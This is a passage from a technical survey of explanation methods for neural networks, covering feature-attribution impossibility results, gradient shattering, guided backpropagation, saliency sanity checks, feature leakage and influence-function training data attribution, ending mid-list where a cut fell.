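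For $L = 1$, $r = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the positive stretch covers 40% of the interval. If ten features vary together, the positive region covers only $0.4^{10}$ of the possible combinations, and detecting the effect with 90% probability takes about 22,000 queries, close to the paper's figure of roughly 20,000. But if the peak is at the end of the interval, half of the stretch falls outside it, and detection with ten features takes about 22 million queries.

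An evenly spaced grid avoids this problem. Three values per feature put every point of the interval within 0.0084 of a grid value, so three queries are guaranteed to be enough for one feature, and $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ for ten. For ten features, $L$ refers to the largest change in any one of them. The number of queries still grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method of querying avoids this in the worst case. The guarantee also depends on knowing $L$.

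### Explanations that rule something out

Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether an explanation gives the user any information about the model beyond the prediction. They start from a class of models that the user considers possible. Some of these models match the prediction at $x_0$, and some of those also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if, on a random finite sample of other inputs, some model that matches the prediction produces a combination of outputs that no model matching both can produce.

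An attribution can exclude a few models and still be uninformative. A decision tree splits the inputs into boxes and gives each box a constant output, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient at $x_0$ rules out trees with a split exactly through $x_0$. But one can move such a split slightly off $x_0$ without changing any output on the sample, so the user has learned nothing about how the model behaves elsewhere.

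Gradients are uninformative on the class of all differentiable functions, because one can change the gradient at $x_0$ by altering the function in a tiny region that contains no sample points. Limiting the slope does not help, because small ripples can still change the gradient while barely changing the output. For example, the ripple $0.001\sin(1000t)$ never exceeds 0.001 in height, but its slope at $t = 0$ is 1. Its curvature reaches 1000, so a curvature limit below 1000 rules it out. Gradients are informative when both slope and curvature have known limits.

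The proof for SHAP is different because SHAP uses outputs far from $x_0$. The marginal SHAP scores at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. With continuous features, a random sample almost surely contains no such input. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sample point in its own small box, give it any output, and adjust the output in some spare region to keep the average, and therefore the SHAP scores, unchanged. A tree of depth at most $K$ has at most $2^K$ boxes, and a large enough sample can occupy all of them.

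SHAP also fails on sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth. It recovers $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$ exactly for these models, but these scores do not constrain the outputs at other inputs.

| Explanation | Uninformative on | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited slope; polynomials of any degree | Limits on slope and curvature; limits on a polynomial's degree and coefficients |
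| Marginal SHAP | Trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | A limit on the depth of a single tree |
| Anchor (a box around the input in which a stated share of inputs gets the same label) | Trees of any depth, if the share is below 100% | A depth limit, or a share of 100% |
| Counterfactual (an input with a different label) | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | A depth limit; a Lipschitz limit plus the model's output at the counterfactual; or proof that no closer input has a different label |

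Günther and colleagues prove that the uninformative cases remain uninformative however many explanations a user collects, provided that the number is finite and the anchors do not overlap. Their definition counts only what a user can rule out with certainty, so many explanations might still make some models unlikely, a possibility they leave for future work.

The positive results are weaker than they may sound, because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around $x_0$. The depth limit is also less useful for commonly used models. A sum of 100 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree of depth up to 600, and the SHAP proof relies on a sample that fills all $2^K$ boxes. The theorem applies to such a model in principle, but no real dataset is large enough for the proof to be useful.

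### Are trained networks the worst case?

Training may never produce the models in these proofs, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on ten small networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For a sample of test inputs, they used the attributions to judge whether increasing a feature raises the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output responds unusually strongly to that feature. They checked these judgments against how the output changed when they moved the feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images.

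The tabular results are the stronger evidence against the objection, because the simpler methods show that the questions there can be answered. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method failed, which suggests that questions about single pixels are hard for reasons other than completeness.

Larger models provide some evidence for the objection. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models while limiting the size of each weight matrix, which let them calculate a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. Their 145-million-parameter model matched the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline, but its bound was $10^{264}$. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. They conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. That is plausible, but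 small activations on one batch do not provide a bound usable in a proof. A version with a bound below 10 reached only 21.2% accuracy.

Other work finds that trained models are simple in a different way. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) masked random subsets of the words in film reviews and recorded the output of a sentiment classifier. They described the output as a sum of terms, each for one group of words. The reviews had 256 to 512 words, so each had at least 2^256 possible groups, but about 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of their full description. *SPEX* (2025) also reports that few groups matter and that those groups are small.

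This shows that trained networks are much less varied than the classes in the theorems. But it doesn't justify scores for single features, because some of the terms that matter are interactions between words. Butler and colleagues reconstructed model outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully with interactions than without them. They also cite a finding that SHAP scores predict masked outputs worse than guessing the average each time, though this is partly because SHAP isn't designed to make that prediction. The masking experiments also don't measure curvature, which the positive result for gradients depends on.

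### What one would have to measure

For gradients, the key quantity is a bound $\beta$ on curvature throughout the neighbourhood of interest. Günther and colleagues derive the error bound from which the guarantee follows. For a change of size $t$ in feature $j$ alone, it becomes

$$\left|f(x + t e_j) - f(x) - t\,\partial_j f(x)\right| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta t^2,$$

where $e_j$ is a step of one unit in that feature. If the slope is 0.5 and $\beta = 4$, any increase in the feature smaller than 0.25 is certain to raise the output. Beyond that, the gradient alone settles nothing.

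A similar calculation works for Integrated Gradients. Dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the average slope along the path, which differs from the slope at the input by at most $\beta\lVert x - x'\rVert/2$. In the one-feature example, a score of $+0.6$ proves that the output rises at $x = 1$ if $\beta$ is below 1.2. This doesn't apply to the flat model in the table because its slope drops abruptly from 0.75 to 0. The condition is much harder to meet when the baseline is far from the input. A uniform mid-grey image with 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 50 units from an all-black baseline, so a pixel's average slope would have to exceed $25\beta$.

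*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves more generally that, on smooth enough models, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and a sensitivity condition equals gradient times input plus a remainder. The paper also bounds the remainder for methods whose scores vary in a controlled way.

$\beta$ is hard to obtain for a trained network. Comparing gradients at sampled points gives only a lower bound on the curvature, because the network may bend more sharply between the samples. An upper bound requires a proof about the network, and multiplying layer by layer can make a bound on slope very loose, as the figure of $10^{264}$ shows. Newhouse and colleagues note that the exact Lipschitz constant is computationally hard to find.

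A bound around a single input may be easier to obtain. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient is informative when it comes with a radius and a proven limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius, even if the class of models is restricted only by a limit on slope. It is doubtful that typical networks meet this condition with a useful radius, since Sarpong and Commey report that raw gradients are not stable in this sense in practice.

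The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, so no finite $\beta$ holds across the jump. Between jumps the network is exactly linear, so the useful quantity is instead the distance from the input to the nearest jump.

For counterfactuals, a Lipschitz bound $L$ on the model's score near the counterfactual is enough to guarantee the labels of nearby inputs. If the score at the counterfactual is 0.3 past the decision threshold and $L = 2$, every input within 0.15 of it has the same label. An auditor who can run the model may prefer to query the model directly instead of using the explanation. A loan applicant usually can't do that, so the lender would have to supply the bound along with the explanation.

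## What do input gradients show in very wide networks?

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to raw gradients, but they have other problems. In a wide ReLU network with random weights, the gradient jumps so often as the input changes that the combined effect of the jumps can be calculated. This calculation helps explain why gradient maps of images look noisy. A related calculation shows why some popular methods for reducing the noise produce sharp pictures that have little to do with the prediction.

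### Gradients in random networks

Take a single number $x$ as input and one hidden layer of $d$ neurons with random weights and thresholds, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - b_i)$. Neuron $i$ is on when $x > b_i$, so

$$f'(x) = \sum_{i:\,b_i < x} w_i.$$

As $x$ increases, it passes one threshold after another, and each crossing adds a random weight to the gradient, so the gradient follows a random walk. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that this walk approaches Brownian motion as the layer widens. Nearby inputs have similar gradients because they share most of their active neurons.

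The gradients at two inputs become less similar as the network gets deeper. In a deep network the gradient is a sum over paths from input to output, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron on it is active. Because the weights are independent with mean zero, different paths are uncorrelated, and the covariance between the gradients at two inputs depends only on how many paths are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the neurons in every layer and that any two inputs both activate a quarter of them. With the usual weight variance of $2/d$, each layer multiplies the variance by $\frac d2\cdot\frac 2d = 1$ and the covariance by $\frac d4\cdot\frac 2d = \frac12$, so the correlation after $L$ layers is $2^{-L}$.

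For 24 layers that is less than one in ten million. The gradient of a random 24-layer network, plotted over a grid of inputs, looked like white noise, an effect called shattering.

Residual networks add each layer's input to its output, so the gradient can also skip the layer. The two multipliers become $1 + 1 = 2$ and $1 + \frac12 = \frac32$, so the correlation is $(3/4)^L$, which still decays exponentially. Most residual networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations across a batch of inputs. If a network uses batch normalisation and multiplies each layer's contribution by a constant $\beta$, the correlation falls only as about $1/(\beta\sqrt L)$ in deep networks. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$.

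This result depends heavily on the assumption about shared neurons. The assumption holds on average with batch normalisation, but without batch normalisation the shared fraction rises with depth. The analysis also applies only to untrained networks, and the authors expect training to reduce shattering. It compares gradients at different inputs, so it doesn't explain why the gradient for a single image varies erratically from pixel to pixel.

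### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Two older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, make gradient maps look much sharper by changing how the signal travels backwards through each ReLU. The ordinary gradient passes through a neuron if the neuron was active. In deconvolution, the signal passes if it is positive, and in guided backpropagation, it passes only if both conditions hold. However, the resulting maps barely change when the user asks about a different class.

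Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained this with a random convolutional network. Its one convolutional layer applies the same $N$ filters $w_i$ to every small patch $y_j$ of the image, and random readout weights $V_{ij}$ combine the results into a class score:

$$f = \sum_{i,j} V_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot y_j).$$

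The signal that returns to patch $j$ is

$$\sum_{i:\,w_i\cdot y_j > 0} h(V_{ij})\,w_i,$$

where $h(V) = V$ for the gradient and $h(V) = \mathrm{ReLU}(V)$ for guided backpropagation. The argument has three steps.

1. The sum includes only filters that point towards the patch. If the filters are Gaussian, their sideways components cancel on average, and what remains points in the direction of $y_j$ itself.
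2. For the gradient, $V_{ij}$ is positive as often as negative, so even this component averages to zero and only noise is left.
3. Guided backpropagation discards the negative $V_{ij}$. The average is then positive, every patch receives a copy of itself, and the overlapping copies add up to the image.

The picture is the same for every class, because each class's readout weights come from the same distribution. The last step also assumes that all patches have about the same norm. If they don't, faint patches come out too bright, because every copy has the same strength.

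The copies grow in proportion to $N$ and the noise in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so the number of filters must be large compared with the number of values in a patch. Convolutional networks meet this condition easily because their filters are small. With 256 filters of size $7\times7\times3$, guided backpropagation on a random network reproduced a photograph of a cat. A fully connected network treats the whole image as one patch, and with 4,096 hidden neurons it produced only noise. Even with 70,000 neurons and an image reduced to $64\times64$, it produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

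Deconvolution ignores whether the neuron was active, so step 1 fails and the result is noise. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region, mostly selects active neurons and so restores the condition that step 1 needs. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer, the deconvolution map became recognisable too.

Nothing in a random network makes it rely on one part of the cat more than another, so an accurate picture of what it relies on should look like noise, and the clear picture is misleading.

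The argument extends approximately to deeper random networks, but for trained ones it is only a heuristic. In the trained image classifier VGG-16, the evidence that two neurons in the first dense layer give nearly the same map is that their weights have similar histograms. This evidence is insufficient, because two lists of numbers can have the same histogram and be completely uncorrelated.

The experiments on trained networks are more convincing. Nie and colleagues altered a photo of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the other two maps hardly changed. Training did affect guided backpropagation, in that the trained convolutional layers filtered out parts of the background, but it made almost no difference whether the dense layers had trained or random weights.

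### Randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for any attribution method. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compares the resulting maps with the originals. The second compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If the maps stay the same, they cannot be explaining what the network learned.

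The gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The maps from both failing methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

In Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps for Inception v3, a classifier of photographs, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. Yet the rank correlation between the original and new signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply gradients by the input (or its difference from a baseline), so the image shows in the map regardless of the gradient. An analyst who judged the maps by eye could easily miss that the scores had changed completely.

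Passing both tests is weak evidence in a method's favor, because a method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would also pass. Raw gradients pass too, but they were close to chance on single-pixel questions in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues.

A method that fails a sanity check can still be useful in some cases. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the check depends on the data. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in trained models and produced visibly different maps for a randomized model. This fits the finding that trained convolutional layers filter out parts of an image. However, a method can pick out the relevant object and still not explain why the network chose one class over another.

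### Products of non-negative matrices

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same insensitivity in several other methods and proved why it occurs in some of them. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a score at the output and distributes it backwards in proportion to each neuron's positive contributions. Each layer therefore multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. After many such multiplications, the pattern of scores usually depends very little on the starting score.

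Suppose every layer multiplies by the first of these matrices:

$$\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the starting signal is $(1,0)$ for one class and $(0,1)$ for another. After five layers with the first matrix, the signals are $(0.502, 0.498)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$, so the two explanations are almost identical. The second matrix, which has a negative entry, rotates both vectors, so they stay perpendicular after any number of layers.

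The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone, and each further multiplication keeps the result inside that cone and normally narrows it. Sixt and colleagues proved that the product converges to a rank-one matrix, whose output always points in the same direction. The proof requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. It doesn't require random weights or large width, but it concerns an infinite product, so how close a real network comes to rank one is an empirical question.

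For a single image in VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues compared this LRP rule's explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" and found them almost identical. After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between them summed to less than 0.0004. Across VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a residual network, every modified method they tested tended towards a single direction except DeepLIFT, whose rule lets positive and negative scores influence each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

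PatternAttribution also failed, although it gave the right answer in the linear problem with a suppressor. A rule that is correct for one linear layer does not necessarily give a correct explanation when applied to many layers in turn.

The proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which applies a ReLU to the backward signal and so isn't a fixed matrix product. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation that covers both guided backpropagation and LRP, based on how closely the attributions align with the input. This explanation doesn't require non-negative matrices.

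### Feature leakage

The plain gradient passes all of these tests, but it can highlight the wrong part of an input, as Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) found in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They built a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each image consists of two $28\times28$ blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same uninformative pattern of lines.

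The trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the networks' gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

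Shah and colleagues proved that leakage occurs in a simplified setting. In the simplest case, the input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label $y = \pm1$, and the other nine are zero. The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer and trains in the feature-learning regime. An earlier theorem shows that if gradient descent converges, it finds a classifier with the largest possible margin for a fixed size of weights, where the margin is the score for the correct label on the worst example. Shah and colleagues showed that one such classifier has equal gradients on the first five coordinates and zero gradients on the rest.

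This happens because training favours networks with a larger margin. One pair of neurons can serve all five positions by adding up the coordinates, which gives a margin of $1/(2\sqrt6) \approx 0.20$. A network with separate detectors for each position would have gradients only where the signal is, but it has to divide its weights among ten neurons, so its margin cannot exceed 0.05. The trained network therefore tends to compute the sum, whose gradient is the same for every input.

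The general theorem allows blocks of several coordinates and noise of less than $1/(10B)$ for $B$ blocks. It shows only that a maximum-margin classifier with leakage exists, so one without leakage might also exist. In practice, a network with 10,000 hidden neurons put equal weight on all five coordinates, as predicted.

The gradient is arguably correct here, since the network adds the five coordinates and changing any of them would change its output equally. But a large gradient does not necessarily mark the evidence for this particular prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix this in the toy data, where the other coordinates are zero, but not in BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block contains lines. Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion (covering part of the image) also highlighted parts of that block.

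Nobody knows in advance which pixels matter in ordinary photographs, so Shah and colleagues tested the gradients indirectly. They trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then compared the networks' accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, two standard image collections, the small-gradient pixels gave higher accuracy whenever they kept less than about 40% of the image. On SVHN, a collection of house-number images, the large-gradient pixels gave higher accuracy. The comparison assumes that the new networks rely on the same features as the original. BlockMNIST avoids this assumption because it is known in advance which pixels matter.

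Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes showed much less leakage, and their large-gradient pixels were more useful than their small-gradient ones. This helps someone who can choose how to train the model, but it doesn't help explain a standard model that has already been trained.

### Smoother maps and what they cost

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) ask how much of the noise in a gradient map comes from the network itself. They measure a map's complexity by its average spatial frequency, which is high for grainy maps, and treat the change in this average after smoothing as a sign of how far the smoothed map departs from the original gradient.

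Their theory uses the kernel regime, where sharp changes in the activation function lead to sharp changes in the learned function. If neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, these should appear as fine grain in the gradient map. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function should therefore give smoother gradients without any processing afterwards. On convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, it did:

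| Network and map | Average frequency (scaled) | Change from that network's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| ReLU, SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| ReLU, Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 |
| Smoothed ReLU, gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| Smoothed ReLU, SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |

The smoother network is a different model, though, and strong smoothing lowered accuracy when Mehrpanah and colleagues trained without an accuracy cap. Their measure of faithfulness gives the gradient a perfect score by definition, even if the gradient leaks, and it can't distinguish two maps that highlight different objects but have the same average frequency. Integrated Gradients changed that frequency by only 0.007 on the ReLU network, but its maps may still disagree with the gradient.

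Depth had little effect on how grainy the maps were. This is consistent with the shattering result, which concerns how gradients vary between inputs rather than between pixels.

### Assumptions and tests on transformers

| Result | Weights | Width | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattering (Balduzzi and colleagues) | Random | Any, if the assumption about shared neurons holds | Pairs of inputs with a quarter of neurons in common |
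| Image recovery (Nie and colleagues) | Random, Gaussian | Many filters per patch | Patches of similar norm |
| Convergence to one direction (Sixt and colleagues) | Random or trained | Any, but many layers | No specific model |
| Leakage (Shah and colleagues) | Trained to the maximum margin | Infinite, feature-learning regime | One signal in a random position, very little noise |
| Smoothness (Mehrpanah and colleagues) | Trained | Infinite, kernel regime | Strongly correlated neighbouring pixels |

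None of these proofs was written for attention layers. The image-recovery argument also needs a ReLU directly after the first filters, and a standard vision transformer has none there.

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured input gradients in vision transformers, and the results only partly fit their theory. A pretrained transformer had smoother gradients than ResNet-50 (0.222 against 0.263), and SmoothGrad changed the transformer's figure by only 0.001. But when they trained two transformers that differed only in activation function, the one with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, had slightly grainier gradients than the one with ReLU (0.248 against 0.239). The theory predicts the opposite, and Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that transformers may correspond to a different kind of kernel.

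*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight-randomisation test to HiT, an interpretable vision transformer whose architecture was built to produce its own explanations. HiT passed because its maps changed substantially when its weights were randomised. Given HiT's special design, this is only weak evidence about gradient maps of ordinary transformers.

Sarpong and Commey still give guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails such checks. It changes the backward pass only at ReLU units, so on a transformer that uses GELU throughout, it would reduce to the plain gradient and pass the checks for that reason alone. Anyone repeating the test on a transformer should first confirm that the method changes the backward pass.

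## Can a prediction be traced back to its training examples?

Attribution methods can score training examples as well as input features. An example's contribution is usually measured by how much a prediction would change if the model were retrained without that example. Training data attribution therefore has a right answer that can be checked by retraining, which feature attribution lacks. Retraining once per example takes far too much compute for a large model, so most methods estimate the change. For linear regression, an exact formula gives the change without retraining.

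### Removing one example from a linear regression

When a linear model with $p$ parameters is fit to $n$ examples by least squares, its predictions depend linearly on the labels, $\hat y_i = \sum_j h_{ij} y_j$. The weights $h_{ij}$ form the hat matrix, $X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. The residual of example $j$ is $e_j = y_j - \hat y_j$.

1. Fit the model without example $j$, and let $\tilde y_j$ be its prediction for that example.
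2. Put example $j$ back with the label $\tilde y_j$. The new model already fits this label perfectly, so refitting it to all $n$ examples would not change it.
3. Removing the example therefore has the same effect as changing its label from $y_j$ to $\tilde y_j$, which changes prediction $i$ by $h_{ij}(\tilde y_j - y_j)$.
4. For $i = j$ this says that $\tilde y_j - \hat y_j = h_{jj}(\tilde y_j - y_j)$, so $\tilde y_j - y_j = -e_j/(1-h_{jj})$.

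The change in prediction $i$ is therefore

$$-\frac{h_{ij}\,e_j}{1-h_{jj}}.$$

Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate this change without refitting. They start with a weight of 1 on every example, calculate how fast the best parameters move as the weight of example $j$ starts to fall, and extrapolate linearly to a weight of zero. The estimated change in the parameters is $C^{-1}g_j$, where $C$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the total loss and $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on example $j$. In least squares, the estimated change in prediction $i$ is $-h_{ij}e_j$. This lacks the denominator in the exact formula because the estimate leaves example $j$'s contribution in $C$.

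Suppose a model predicts rent as a fixed price per room. Four one-room flats rent for €1,000 each and a two-room flat rents for €4,000, so least squares gives €1,500 per room. Without the two-room flat the price is €1,000, a drop of €500. That flat has $h_{jj} = 0.5$, and the influence function predicts a drop of only €250.

The leverage $h_{jj}$ lies between 0 and 1 and averages $p/n$ over the training set. With a hundred examples per parameter, the average is 0.01 and the missing denominator hardly matters, but with two it is 0.5. If the model has enough parameters to fit every label exactly, every residual is zero and so is every influence estimate, even though retraining without an example may change the predictions.

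*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) restores the denominator for models such as logistic regression, using an adapted form of leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions on fixed features of images, text and sound, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, and refitted the models. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the removal, while the rescaled estimates were close to the true effect in nearly every case.

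For a group of examples, the method adds up the individual estimates, and the sum can be far off when the group contains duplicates. If a linear regression has two identical examples, each with leverage 0.4 and residual $e$, removing both changes the prediction at that input by $0.8e/(1-0.8) = 4e$, but the two rescaled estimates add up to only $1.33e$. The paper's accuracy theorem excludes such cases by assuming that different examples barely overlap.

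A Newton step recomputes the curvature after the removal, so it is exact for any group in least squares. However, it needs a new matrix inverse for each group. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses logistic regression with Gaussian inputs when $p$ and the number of removed examples $r$ are both far below $\sqrt n$. For random groups, the average error of the Newton step is of order $rp/n^2$, up to logarithmic factors. If $p$ is much larger than $r$, the average error of influence functions is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{p/r}$, which is ten when one example is removed and the model has 100 parameters.

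### The same formula in the kernel regime

A network in the kernel regime is linear in its parameters, so the derivation still applies. With squared error and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the distance from the initial weights, the hat matrix becomes $K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $K$ contains the tangent kernel's value for every pair of training inputs. The four steps remain valid because an example that the model fits perfectly adds nothing to the loss.

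Zhang and Zhang (2021) proved in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* that this formula predicts the true effect of retraining on test loss to any desired accuracy for a sufficiently wide network with one hidden ReLU layer and fixed readout weights. The required width grows at least as fast as $n^8$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For the 5,000 images in their experiments, $n^8$ is about $4\times10^{29}$ neurons, before counting the other factors.

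The experiments used networks 10,000 to 80,000 neurons wide, far narrower than the theorem requires, and the formula still worked. On two-class versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes rose from about 0.97 at the smallest width to above 0.995 at the largest. The theorem therefore greatly overstates the width needed, at least for networks this shallow.

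The standard influence estimate is much less accurate when regularisation is weak. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$, every leverage is at least $\lambda_{\min}/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda)$, and the estimate understates the change in a prediction by at least that fraction. When $\lambda = \lambda_{\min}$, it misses at least half the change. Zhang and Zhang proved a similar bound for the test loss, with a small correction.

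### Kernel surrogates for trained networks

In networks that learn features, the kernel changes during training, so a surrogate can instead use the kernel computed at the trained weights. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear classifier to such kernel values and checked whether it agreed with the network on test inputs. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between the surrogate's confidence in the correct class and the network's was 0.70 to 0.88. At 0.70, the two models put about 85% of pairs of inputs in the same order. The correlation was 0.78 for BERT-base, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The surrogates' accuracy was within 2.2 percentage points of the networks'.

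Engel and colleagues define an example's attribution as its term in the surrogate's weighted sum over training examples, which differs from the effect of removing the example. In the rent model, the two-room flat contributes €1,000 of the €1,500 per room, but removing it lowers the price by only €500 because the other flats then get more weight.

In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) write the output of a finite network trained by gradient descent as an exact sum, with one term for each training example at each step. This requires an untrained network that gives the same output for every input, and a record of the weights at every step. The sum describes the training run that took place. Removing an example would change the later weights and therefore the other examples' terms, so subtracting its terms from the sum does not generally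 give the output of a network trained without it.

Engel and colleagues also tried to trace predictions to poisoned data. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and gave those images a label of their choice. They then flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images under the kernel were poisoned. Their main kernel detected every poisoned test image with 99.99% precision. A version without normalisation detected 99.97% of them with the same precision, although its surrogate barely agreed with the network on poisoned images ($\tau = 0.13$, against 0.57). A kernel can therefore identify poisoned training images even when its surrogate is not faithful to the network.

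In their normalised kernel, no small group of examples dominated any prediction they examined, so showing a user only the top few examples could be misleading. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also uses the kernel at the trained weights, but scores examples by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without them. The score for a single example has no sign, so it cannot show whether that example was helpful or harmful.

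### What fails in deep networks

The influence-function formula assumes a single best set of parameters and an invertible Hessian. If a model's output depends only on $w_1 + w_2$, all the weights along a line are equally good. The loss has no curvature along that line, so the Hessian has no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity to the Hessian or an approximation of it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses damping.

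Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from new weights and may reach a different minimum, whereas influence functions describe small moves from the current one.
- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the current weights.
- If training stopped early, retraining can also reflect the effect of further training.
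- The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation.
- The software inverts the Hessian only approximately.

The first three parts accounted for most of the gap in tasks ranging from regression to language modelling. The other two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate how the trained model would change if it had to do worse on a given training example while keeping its weights and other predictions close to what they were. This estimate is useful for finding mislabelled examples, but it doesn't show a copyright holder what the model would have been like if it had been trained without their work.

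In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) instead ask how far attribution scores can move when the training data change slightly. They use TRAK, which linearises the network around its trained weights. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, directions in which the features hardly vary inflated the usual bounds more than 10,000-fold, so those bounds could not certify the order of any pair of examples. When they measured changes relative to the features' covariance, they certified 68.7% of pairs. These certificates concern the stability of the linearised scores, which may still disagree with the results of retraining.

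### Influence functions without convexity

Two training runs on the same data usually give different networks, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues therefore define an example's influence as the change in the distribution of outputs over training runs when that example is removed. The change can be measured in the mean, the variance or the whole distribution. They predicted that removing certain MNIST examples would change the variance of an output but hardly change its mean, and confirmed this by retraining.

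They argue that this randomness explains much of the poor agreement with leave-one-out retraining. Suppose an output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one example shifts its mean by 0.001. That shift equals two standard errors only after about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it.

Their main theorem links influence functions to unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through every step of training. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the weights at step $t$ change as example $j$ loses weight. With full-batch gradient descent and learning rate $\eta$, differentiating the update gives

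$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta C_t)\,r_t + \eta g_j,$$

where $C_t$ is now the Hessian of the average loss. If this settles down, then $Cr = g_j$, so in every direction with curvature $r$ is the influence function $C^{-1}g_j$. In a flat direction $C$ is zero, and $r$ keeps growing unless $g_j$ is zero there too.

The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent and doesn't require a convex loss. It applies to runs that converge to a local minimum rather than a saddle point, and it assumes that:

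- the Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and Lipschitz;
- the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares;
- the weights and $r_t$ stay bounded;
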